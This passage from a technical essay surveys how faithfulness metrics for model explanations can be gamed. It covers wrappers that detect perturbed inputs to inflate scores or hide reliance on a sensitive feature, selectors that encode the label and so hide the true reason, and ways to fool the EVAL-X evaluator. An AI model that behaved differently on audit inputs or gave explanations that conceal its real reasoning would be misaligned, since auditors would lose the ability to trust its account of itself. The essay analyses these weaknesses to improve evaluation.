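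BEE's insertion scores are also deterministic for a given map, but the maps vary at random, so the same arithmetic describes how the scores rise with the number of maps. In the version with a fixed mixture of baselines, the average insertion score rose from 50.66 with four maps per image to 51.15 with eight, 51.79 with 16, 52.63 with 32 and 53.12 with 64. These averages are close to what the formula predicts if the scores of the maps for one image have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Extrapolating to a single map gives roughly 48.7, barely above the best rival's 48.14. This rough estimate suggests that most of BEE's three-point lead on this metric came from having eight attempts when the other methods had one.

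Repeating the test on the same metric would give the winning map exactly the same score, so it can't show whether that map is more faithful than the seven that BEE discarded. Selection may have picked a map that reflects the model better, but if the maps are equally faithful and differ only in, say, how sharply they divide the image, it has raised the score without improving faithfulness.

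## High scores earned on inputs with parts removed

Comprehensiveness, deletion and similar metrics run a model on inputs with words or pixels removed. Training data rarely includes such inputs, such as a film review without its five strongest words or a photograph with grey holes in it. The model's confidence may therefore fall because the input is unusual rather than because evidence was lost.

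In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy an image classifier can lose because damaged photographs are unlike those it was trained on. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images, so most of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on damaged photographs.

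Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening. They say that for a given trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the change in output. The problem is that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, and it partly reflects other things. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explainer "removes" a word by swapping in a placeholder that never appeared in the training data. Each word's importance is then the model's confidence when given the word minus its confidence when given the placeholder. The confidence for the placeholder depends largely on the network's random starting weights and its designers' choices, so the importance scores partly depend on them too.

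### A wrapper that gets nearly perfect scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this weakness can push comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They left the explainer alone and put a wrapper around the classifier. Inside the wrapper, a second BERT model, the case detector, inspects each input and decides whether it is a whole text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale removed. In the last two cases it also has to say which class the classifier had predicted for the whole text, so with $K$ classes there are $2K + 1$ possible answers. The wrapper then sets the output:

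- For a whole text, it passes on the classifier's own answer.
- For a rationale on its own, it reports a confidence of 1 in the predicted class.
- For a text without its rationale, it reports a confidence of 0 in the predicted class.

In the earlier sentiment example, the wrapper keeps the model's output for the whole sentence at 0.90, but changes the output without the two-word rationale from 0.35 to 0 and the output for the rationale alone from 0.80 to 1. This raises comprehensiveness from 0.55 to 0.90 and lowers sufficiency (lower is better) from 0.10 to −0.10. The prediction and the two highlighted words do not change.

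No model can do better than this on both scores together. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the confidence on the whole text:

$$[m(x) - m(x \setminus r)] - [m(x) - m(r)] = m(r) - m(x \setminus r) \le 1$$

Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency reaches its maximum of 1 only when the model is completely confident on the rationale alone and has no confidence on the rest of the text. The model's confidence on the whole text, $m(x)$, determines how much each score contributes to that maximum, because comprehensiveness can't exceed $m(x)$ and sufficiency can't go below $m(x) - 1$. In the example, the difference rises from 0.45 to 1.

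Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on the ERASER datasets, using the top 10% of words as the rationale. Movies contains film reviews, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. They define sufficiency with the opposite sign, so the table shows their figures converted to the convention used so far. Each cell gives the score before and after wrapping.

| Dataset and source of rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (at most 1) |
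|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Movies, integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| Movies, LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Movies, random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
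| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 | 0.16 → 1.00 |

The classifier's F1 score on whole texts stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. Across datasets and explainers, the detector correctly identified 99% of whole texts, so their predictions and explanations almost never changed. The wrapped scores are below 1 mainly because the detector sometimes misclassifies texts with parts removed.

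On Movies, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above unwrapped LIME's 0.38, although a random rationale has nothing to do with the model. These figures may be misprinted, because the published table gives exactly the same numbers for random words on BoolQ. They probably belong to BoolQ, since the paper's other figures suggest that the classifier's average confidence on whole Movies reviews was about 0.99, which rules out the row's sufficiency of −0.12. The conclusion doesn't depend on this row, because random words also rose from 0.05 to 0.65 on Evidence Inference, a set of questions about clinical trials, where unwrapped LIME scored 0.16.

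To report zero confidence in the class the classifier had chosen, the detector must first identify that class from the remaining words. The wrapper therefore achieves high comprehensiveness by using the evidence left after the rationale is removed, even though a high score is supposed to mean that little evidence is left.

### Does this need a rigged model?

One objection is that nobody would build such a model by accident. Most developers who tune an explainer leave the classifier unchanged, so they can't use the wrapper. If LIME outscores integrated gradients on an unchanged classifier, Hsia and colleagues' experiment gives no reason to suspect cheating.

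Some people would have a motive to cheat, however. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built an earlier wrapper to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. LIME and SHAP also work by running the model on altered inputs, so a wrapper that detects those inputs can give unbiased outputs on them and keep discriminating on real ones. That attack produces a false explanation, whereas Hsia and colleagues keep the explanation and inflate its score, which could make a poor explainer look trustworthy to an auditor who checks only the numbers. They also reject the idea that this is mere gaming, arguing that a benchmark exists to make people optimise it, and they compare it to image classification, where lower error on ImageNet required real progress.

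A model could also learn the same behaviour in training without anyone intending it. If developers add insertion and deletion scores to a classifier's training objective, the network can satisfy it by relying more on the features in its saliency maps, or by learning to recognise inputs with parts removed and classify them differently. The second solution is evidently easy to learn, since the case detector was an ordinary BERT model that needed only three passes through its training data. Hsia and colleagues didn't train a classifier directly on the scores, so their experiment doesn't show how often training would produce this behaviour.

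Hase and colleagues have the closest evidence on models that nobody deliberately manipulated. On each of six text datasets, they trained ten BERT models in the ordinary way and another ten with an added copy of each text. The copy had the same label but kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This made texts with missing words more like the second group's training data. When the researchers removed random words as a check, the second group kept up to 22.9 percentage points more accuracy than the ordinary models. Its accuracy on whole texts was only 0.7 points lower on average.

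They then compared explainers on both groups. One was LIME, and another was a local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a candidate rationale and keeps those that improve the score. These are the comprehensiveness scores on the five datasets in their main comparison, rescaled to run up to 1:

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary models | Search, ordinary models | LIME, mask-trained models | Search, mask-trained models |
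|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Every score is lower on the mask-trained models. Hase and colleagues attribute this to ordinary models being easier to exploit, since an optimiser can more easily find a set of words whose removal sends their confidence to 0 or 1. The search's lead over LIME also shrank on every dataset except SNLI, where it grew from 0.06 to 0.11. On BoolQ, it fell from 0.21 to 0.12. If the search had only been finding better evidence, there would be no obvious reason for its lead to shrink once the models had been trained on masked inputs.

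These differences don't measure the inflation exactly, because mask training also changes the model. A model trained on inputs with missing words may spread its reliance over more words, so that removing any few of them really does matter less. But the pattern suggests that some of the score on an ordinary model arises because inputs with words removed are unlike its training data, and that tuning increases this share. The pattern is also relevant to Zhou and Shah's beam search, which they ran on an ordinarily trained classifier.

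### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues had proposed a repair together with their diagnosis. Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), gives the model a chance to get used to the gaps:

1. Run the explainer on every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the damaged training images.
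4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the explainer.

The new model was trained on images with grey pixels, so their novelty can no longer cause a drop. Hooker and colleagues compared variants of three basic methods on three image collections, and trained five networks on each damaged dataset. The familiar explainers they tested, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network), did no better than picking pixels at random, and often did worse. Two methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of an explainer's outputs over several noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those outputs.

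ROAR has an acknowledged problem with redundancy. If two parts of an image carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original model relied heavily on one of them. A more basic problem is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, while the explanation is about the original one. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. But an input can be informative about the label without the original model using it.

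Their own artificial example shows the difference. They generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four have any connection with the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

Here $z$ is the signal, and the vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries. The random number $\eta$ is noise that affects all 16 features in proportions given by $d$, and $\epsilon$ is a little extra noise in each feature. They fitted a linear model and then removed features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the twelve unconnected to the signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the first of the four informative features was removed, and they count this as a success for ROAR.

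The fitted linear model does use the twelve other features, however. The shared noise is much larger than the signal, and the model can estimate it from those features and subtract it. The least-squares weights are proportional to

$$a - \frac{d \cdot a}{0.01 + \|d\|^2}\, d$$

which is generally not zero in the last twelve places. Removing those features spoils the subtraction, so the model's accuracy falls because it has lost something it was relying on. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise with the four remaining features. ROAR correctly identifies where the information about the label is, but an explanation of the original model should give some credit to all 16 features.

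### What the shape of the gap gives away

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the blanked-out regions can reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer highlights the object, so the test blanks it out. The retrained model can still get every answer right by using the position of the blank region. The good explainer then gets a very low score because accuracy doesn't fall.

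They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask that marks the removed pixels and $x'$ for the damaged image,

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to make out in the damaged image, but grey patches make the mask obvious, so the third term no longer cancels the second.

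Rong and colleagues found that the leak was very large. They trained a network on masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without any pixel values. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their fix, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones) and adds slight noise. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, it solves for all their values together. The filled patches are blurry but much harder to spot than grey ones.

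To see whether this helped, Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A sound test should give roughly the same ranking both ways. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with grey patches, meaning essentially no agreement, and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one explainer from 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and the test again evaluated the original model rather than a retrained one. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD, specifically to guard against leakage through the mask.

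Agreement between two removal orders doesn't establish that either ranking is right. Developers can raise both ROAR and ROAD scores with one line of code that blurs the saliency maps before scoring. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about how the model works, and it may destroy some. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested a Gaussian blur in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, making 81 comparisons each for ROAR and ROAD across three image collections, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, though some of the differences were small.

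The probable reason is that images are repetitive on a small scale. Scattered missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, but a solid missing block removes everything in its area. Song and colleagues randomly removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. Retrained networks were right 71% of the time with scattered pixels missing and 28% with a rectangle missing, though neither pattern contained any information about the model. The shape of the removed area may also account for part of ROAR's original ranking. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, and they left the reason to future work.

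A developer who tuned a smoothing setting against either test would therefore tend to end up with smoother maps, whatever the model was doing.

### Making the gaps familiar

Hase and colleagues' mask-trained models avoid some of these difficulties. The same network makes the predictions and is tested on the masked inputs, so no second model is involved. The masks used in training are random, so the network cannot learn the class from them. Hase and colleagues conclude that developers of such models "should be comfortable optimizing" for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

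This is probably too generous. Their method requires training the model with masks, so it can't assess a model already in use that was trained without them. They concede that it may not remove the influence of the random seed entirely. Random masks also differ from the ones that an explainer produces. Random deletion is unlikely to remove all of a text's emotive words, but a search for high scores targets such unusual cases. Fragments also remain distinguishable from whole texts even when the model is familiar with them. Someone could put Hsia and colleagues' wrapper around a mask-trained model, and the case detector should work about as well as before.

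*F-Fidelity*, by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), makes the idea usable on existing models by fine-tuning a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to some fraction $\beta$ of the input. The same copy works for every explainer being compared, whereas ROAR needs new models for each. The test then removes only a random portion of the highlighted features, and never more than $\beta$ of the input. For example, if an explainer highlights 400 of an image's 1,000 patches, a test that removes half of the highlighted patches would normally remove 200. With $\beta = 0.1$ it removes only 100, because the copy was not fine-tuned on images with more than that missing.

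Zheng and colleagues also checked metrics against a known ranking. They made six versions of an explainer's maps by adding increasing amounts of random noise, from none to 100%. A sound metric should rank these versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well each metric did this on two image collections when the most important pixels were removed, with the signs adjusted so that 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse. Grad-CAM is an explainer that draws coarse maps from a late layer of the network, and R-Fidelity is an earlier version of the test without the fine-tuning.

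| Metric | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second column, noisier maps scored better under two older metrics, plain removal and ROAR, so a developer who tuned against either one would have made the explanations steadily worse. F-Fidelity ranked the maps mostly correctly. The problem did not appear in every test. When Zheng and colleagues removed the *least* important pixels instead, all four metrics ranked the maps perfectly, and on sentiment classification with a small text model, plain removal did as well as F-Fidelity.

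Putting maps with 0%, 20% and 40% noise in the right order is also easier than the comparisons a developer usually has to make. Two settings of the same explainer may differ subtly, while adding noise mainly tests whether a metric detects gross damage. Noise also makes smooth maps less smooth, so a metric that responded only to smoothness could pass the test. F-Fidelity still has some of ROAR's problem with substitute models, because the fine-tuned copy may rely on different features from the original.

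### Allowing only changes the model was trained on

The most recent proposal, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), makes the requirement part of the definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only if it meets two conditions. The first, "agreement", requires its numbers to predict what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal features. The second, "validity", requires the model to have been trained on changes of that kind. Replacing words with zeros or random tokens fails the second condition for most models, because the output then depends on how the model extrapolates.

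Madsen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. It is a masked diffusion model, which learns by restoring text in which anything from none to all of the words have been hidden, so hidden words are an ordinary part of its training data. To measure a word's importance, they hide it and record the change in the model's raw score for the output. They report that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The requirement therefore doesn't seem to rule out capable models, though it does rule out most existing ones, including nearly all the classifiers in this line of research.

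Using valid inputs removes one source of error from a removal test, but not the others. Hiding one word at a time is still occlusion, only with a better placeholder, so it would still give no credit to the two strong words in the review "great, superb, tidy". Those attributions perfectly predict the effect of every single-word change, so they would pass the agreement condition unless the test also included changes to several words at once.

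The condition also depends on what the model learned to do with incomplete inputs. Hsia and colleagues trained their case detector on the inputs that the metrics use, rationales alone and texts without them, so the wrapped classifier arguably satisfies validity as Madsen and colleagues word it. Steerling-8B, by contrast, is trained to reconstruct the original text from a text with gaps, which favours answers based on the words that remain. If a developer instead rewarded a model for losing confidence whenever its rationale was missing, incomplete inputs would become just as familiar, but the model could earn the reward by behaving like the wrapped classifier.

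## Explanations that give away the prediction instead of the reason

When a selector picks out a rationale and a separate predictor classifies from it alone, developers usually train the two together to be accurate. This undermines the design's apparent guarantee that the rationale shows what the predictor used.

Nearly every film review contains both a full stop and a comma. Hsia and colleagues describe a selector that outputs a full stop when the review is positive and a comma when it is negative. The predictor only has to learn which mark goes with which label. If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor is 100% accurate from the explanation alone. But the mark only encodes the selector's classification, so a reader learns nothing about what made any review positive.

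Researchers use the term "encoding" for explanations that reveal the prediction through which features they select rather than through the evidence in those features. Making the predictor familiar with incomplete inputs doesn't help, because it has been trained on them all along.

### Why joint training produces codes

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found the problem in two popular learned explainers, L2X and INVASE. Write $s$ for the selection, $m(x,s)$ for the input with everything else masked, and $q$ for the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label $y$. Joint training maximises

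$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

where $R$ is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. (L2X fixes the number in advance instead.) Nothing in this objective requires the predictor to use the *values* of the selected features, and the penalty favours a code because codes are shorter than evidence. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature.

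Images of handwritten digits have ten classes and 784 pixels, so a selector can reserve one pixel position for each digit. With one pixel per image, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image.

A code can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. A heart scan is informative if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if troponin is normal. A selector can check the troponin level and then select only the relevant image, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. The clinician sees a sensible piece of evidence, which makes this code harder to notice than a stray comma, and never learns that the blood test mattered.

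In artificial data with one such deciding feature, L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%, although it mattered for all of them. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) explains why the rate might be near half. Suppose only the sign of the feature matters, and the system fills in unselected features with zero. The selector can leave the feature out whenever its value is positive, and the predictor can learn to treat a zero as "positive". This loses no accuracy and selects one fewer feature on half the inputs, so it scores better on the training objective than always selecting the feature. In that paper's runs, INVASE selected the deciding feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. Correcting this omission would have raised the share of important features that INVASE found from 83–90% to more than 99%.

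The problem also affects networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, and present part of the graph as the explanation. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that these networks can be accurate while their explanations are unrelated to how they infer the labels. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but they can also emerge unintentionally. Azzolin and colleagues propose a new faithfulness metric that flags both cases.

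### An evaluator trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues designed a test, EVAL-X, to expose codes. It uses a separate evaluator that has no chance to adapt to the selector:

1. Train the evaluator to predict labels from inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being masked, whatever the input contains.
2. Run the explainer on new inputs.
3. Give the evaluator only the selected features and measure its accuracy.

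In the evaluator's training data, full stops remain unmasked as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. A lone full stop should therefore not help it predict a review's sentiment, and its accuracy on the punctuation code should be close to chance. ROAR does not protect against this code, because its retrained model can learn the code from the explainer's masks.

On the digits, the gap between each system's own accuracy and the evaluator's was large for the jointly trained explainers:

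| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Predicting the digit from the single pixel L2X selected was little better than guessing at random among the ten digits. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own explainer, trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and trains its selector to do well with that predictor. This in effect tunes REAL-X to EVAL-X, so its good result in the table is weak evidence.

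Other tests support REAL-X better. It selected the deciding feature every time in the artificial data. Two radiologists also compared four explainers on 50 chest X-rays, judging whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best explainer had 2.29. These rankings measure plausibility, but they are also some evidence that the selections aren't a crude code for the prediction, since a few arbitrary squares wouldn't support a diagnosis.

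### Getting past the evaluator

Hsia and colleagues devised two ways to game EVAL-X, in addition to the wrapper that inflates comprehensiveness. Both build the explanation from the predicted label, without any information about how the model reached it. Jethani and colleagues had expected encoding to make the evaluator's accuracy much lower than the model's, and Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at a drop of 10 percentage points. Their BERT classifier was right on 92.5% of film reviews, so an evaluator accuracy below about 82.5% would indicate encoding.

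One method only counts words. For each word in a review, it divides the word's frequency in training reviews with the predicted label by its frequency in the other training reviews. The explanation is the $k$ words with the highest ratios.

| Words in the explanation | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

These are averages over five evaluators trained from different random seeds. The ten-word explanations pass on average, but the standard deviation is 5.4 points, so they would probably have failed with some evaluators. With fifty words, the standard deviation is 1.2 points and the explanations pass easily.

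The other method gives the evaluator the words of a review one at a time until it outputs the model's predicted label, then presents that word as the explanation. The evaluator therefore agrees with the model wherever such a word exists, so one word per review is enough for it to match the model's accuracy.

Someone without access to the evaluator can train copies of it, since the training procedure is simple and uses the classifier's own training data. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies and combined their votes. The real evaluator's accuracy was 84.0% with one word, fell below the cutoff to 80.0% with ten, and recovered to 83.0% with fifty and 91.0% with a hundred. Using one copy gave much less consistent results.

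A developer who tunes a selector against EVAL-X does something similar without intending to cheat. The tuning searches for features that make an evaluator output the right label, and some of those features may work only because of that evaluator's quirks.

### Are telling words a code?

The word-counting method is less clearly a cheat than the punctuation code. It is likely to select words such as "superb" from a positive review, and these are evidence that the review is positive. If the selected words had been an arbitrary code, the evaluator's accuracy would have stayed near chance. Hsia and colleagues describe EVAL-X as "more concerned with justifying the label" than with explaining the model, and by that standard the explanations deserve a fairly good score.

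Explanations that give away the prediction are still poor explanations of the model. If one classifier relies on adjectives and another on a star rating in the last line, both get the same explanation whenever they predict the same label. Jethani and colleagues allow for training the evaluator on a model's predictions instead of the true labels. This would bring the test closer to the model, but anyone could still produce such explanations by counting word frequencies by predicted label.

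A long review also tends to contain both praise and complaints. The method picks out the praise when given the label "positive" and the complaints when given "negative". Supplying the wrong label on purpose would be a useful check. If the evaluator then usually predicted that wrong label, its high accuracy would mostly reflect the label used to produce the explanation. Hsia and colleagues don't report such a check, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 92.4% comes from evidence and how much from the choice of words.

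### A formal definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that separates these two contributions. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ a variable that equals 1 when the explainer selects exactly that set. An explanation method encodes if, for some explanations that it has a positive probability of producing,

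$$p(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) \neq p(y \mid x_v)$$

In words, the explainer's choice of these features carries information about the label that their values do not. This covers both the punctuation code and explanations that contain some real evidence. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", an explainer might select "terrible" because it most strongly suggests a negative review on its own. But the word describes the day, so selecting it makes it look like stronger evidence about the film than it is.

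Puli and colleagues use a small example to test existing scores. The input is three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the label copies $a$ with 90% probability, and otherwise it copies $b$ with 90% probability. An explainer looks at $c$ and selects only the relevant bit, $a$ or $b$. Someone who knows only that $a = 1$ should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who also knows that the explainer chose $a$ can infer that $c = 1$ and raise this to 0.9. The explainer therefore encodes, just as the one that hid the troponin test did.

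ROAR gives this explainer the best possible score, because the remaining bits contain no information about the label once the relevant one is gone. EVAL-X does better if it scores the evaluator by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label:

| Explanation | Score (higher is better) | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the relevant bit | −0.33 | No |
| Relevant bit only | −0.44 | Yes |
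| $c$ only | −0.69 | No |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but the proof assumes the explainer can select as many features as it needs. Requiring sparse explanations, for example by limiting them to one feature, can rule out the explanation that would have scored highest and leave an encoding explanation with the best score.

REAL-X behaved this way when Puli and colleagues limited it to one selection. It matched the encoding explanation on at least 80% of inputs in simulations like this one, and on every input in an image task where a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. Its perfect record on Jethani and colleagues' artificial data came from a version that could select more features, with a penalty for doing so.

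Accuracy is a worse basis for the test than log-probability. In the three-bit example, an evaluator given only the relevant bit is right 90% of the time, as often as one given all three, so there is no drop to detect. Puli and colleagues found that several encoding explanations got the best possible score when scored by accuracy or AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives. Both Jethani and colleagues and Hsia and colleagues used these two measures.

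### A score that penalises encoding

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the log-probability version of EVAL-X:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v)\big]$$

The expectation is the average information that the selection gives about the label beyond what the selected values give, and it is zero only for an explainer that doesn't encode. In the three-bit example it is about 0.10. With $\alpha = 20$, the value they used throughout, the encoding explanation's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. They prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. For two equally common classes, any score below −0.69 is a sign of encoding.

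They used this threshold to test explanations from Llama 3, a language model that nobody had tuned to these scores. The inputs were 10,000 artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked for the sentiment and the words that determined it, including every word the model had looked at. For more than 70% of the inputs, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the second sentence, which was needed to tell which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. However, the prompt also asked for as few words as possible, which encouraged omissions.

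A good STRIPE-X score doesn't mean that an explanation is faithful. An explainer that always selects the same irrelevant feature doesn't encode, because its choice never varies. It therefore outranks an encoding explanation that includes real evidence. The score also depends on trained models that estimate its two parts. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which the evaluator's output is wrongly certain for two features that are pure noise, and an explainer that selects those features gets a perfect EVAL-X score. Hsia and colleagues exploited the same kind of weakness by querying the evaluator.

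The penalty is also hard to estimate when explanations vary a lot. For Llama 3, Puli and colleagues kept only the five most common selections. In ordinary reviews, almost every explanation would select a different set of word positions, so there would be few repeated examples to learn from. Puli and colleagues didn't test STRIPE-X on Hsia and colleagues' hundred-word explanations, where this problem would be severe.

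### Taking away the signal

Ellinson and colleagues try to prevent codes during training instead of detecting them afterwards. Their explainer, Hide&Seek, still trains its selector and predictor together, but it blends each feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the data instead of filling gaps with zeros. It uses more of the random value for features it scores as less important. This leaves no fixed marker to tell the predictor that a feature is missing. In the artificial data, Hide&Seek found the deciding feature on every input in its median run. When the features were strongly correlated, it still found it more than 99.4% of the time.

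The method is theoretically guaranteed to prevent leakage only if it either keeps or replaces each feature completely, and draws replacements that are consistent with the features it keeps. In practice it blends features with their replacements and draws each replacement independently, so a predictor could in principle learn to spot implausible combinations. The experiments showed no sign of this.

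However, preventing the code didn't make the selections accurate. Ellinson and colleagues also tested Hide&Seek on real credit-card records, with artificial labels that depended on a deciding feature. Between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant to the label, about the same as for INVASE.

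## Choosing the metric, its settings and the model being explained

A developer can improve a faithfulness result without changing the explanations. There is no ground truth to show which of a metric's settings are right, so researchers tend to copy settings from earlier papers, which use different ones. A developer can therefore try several accepted settings and report whichever favours their preferred explainer.

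### Settings that change the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, measured how much the choice of settings can change a fidelity score. Their score is a version of deletion, the area under the model's confidence curve as pixels are removed, so lower is better. They used only settings already common in the literature. Three step sizes for removing pixels, three replacements for the missing pixels (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a blur), and the choice of whether to normalise the attributions first gave 18 combinations.

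They compared plain gradients, Kernel SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the replacement moved LRP from last place to first:

| Explainer | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

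They then automated the choice in two ways. One search looks for the settings that give a single explainer its best score. It cut LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86, but this probably exaggerates the effect. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps and removing 56 takes only 14. In another of their experiments, all three explainers' scores were 48% of their default values, which suggests that the area under the curve shrinks with the number of steps. If LRP's best settings used the larger steps, the model's average confidence along the curve fell from about 0.90 to 0.56, which is still a large improvement given that the explanations didn't change.

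The other search tries to make a favoured explainer $e_m$ beat its rivals. For a score $F$ where higher is better, it looks through the accepted settings $A$ for

$$\max_{a \in A}\; F(e_m; a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(e_{m'}; a)$$

This is better evidence, because every explainer is scored under the same settings. The table shows which explainer came first.

| Dataset | Default settings | Tuned for LRP | Tuned for gradient | Tuned for Kernel SHAP |
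|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | LRP | Gradient | Gradient |
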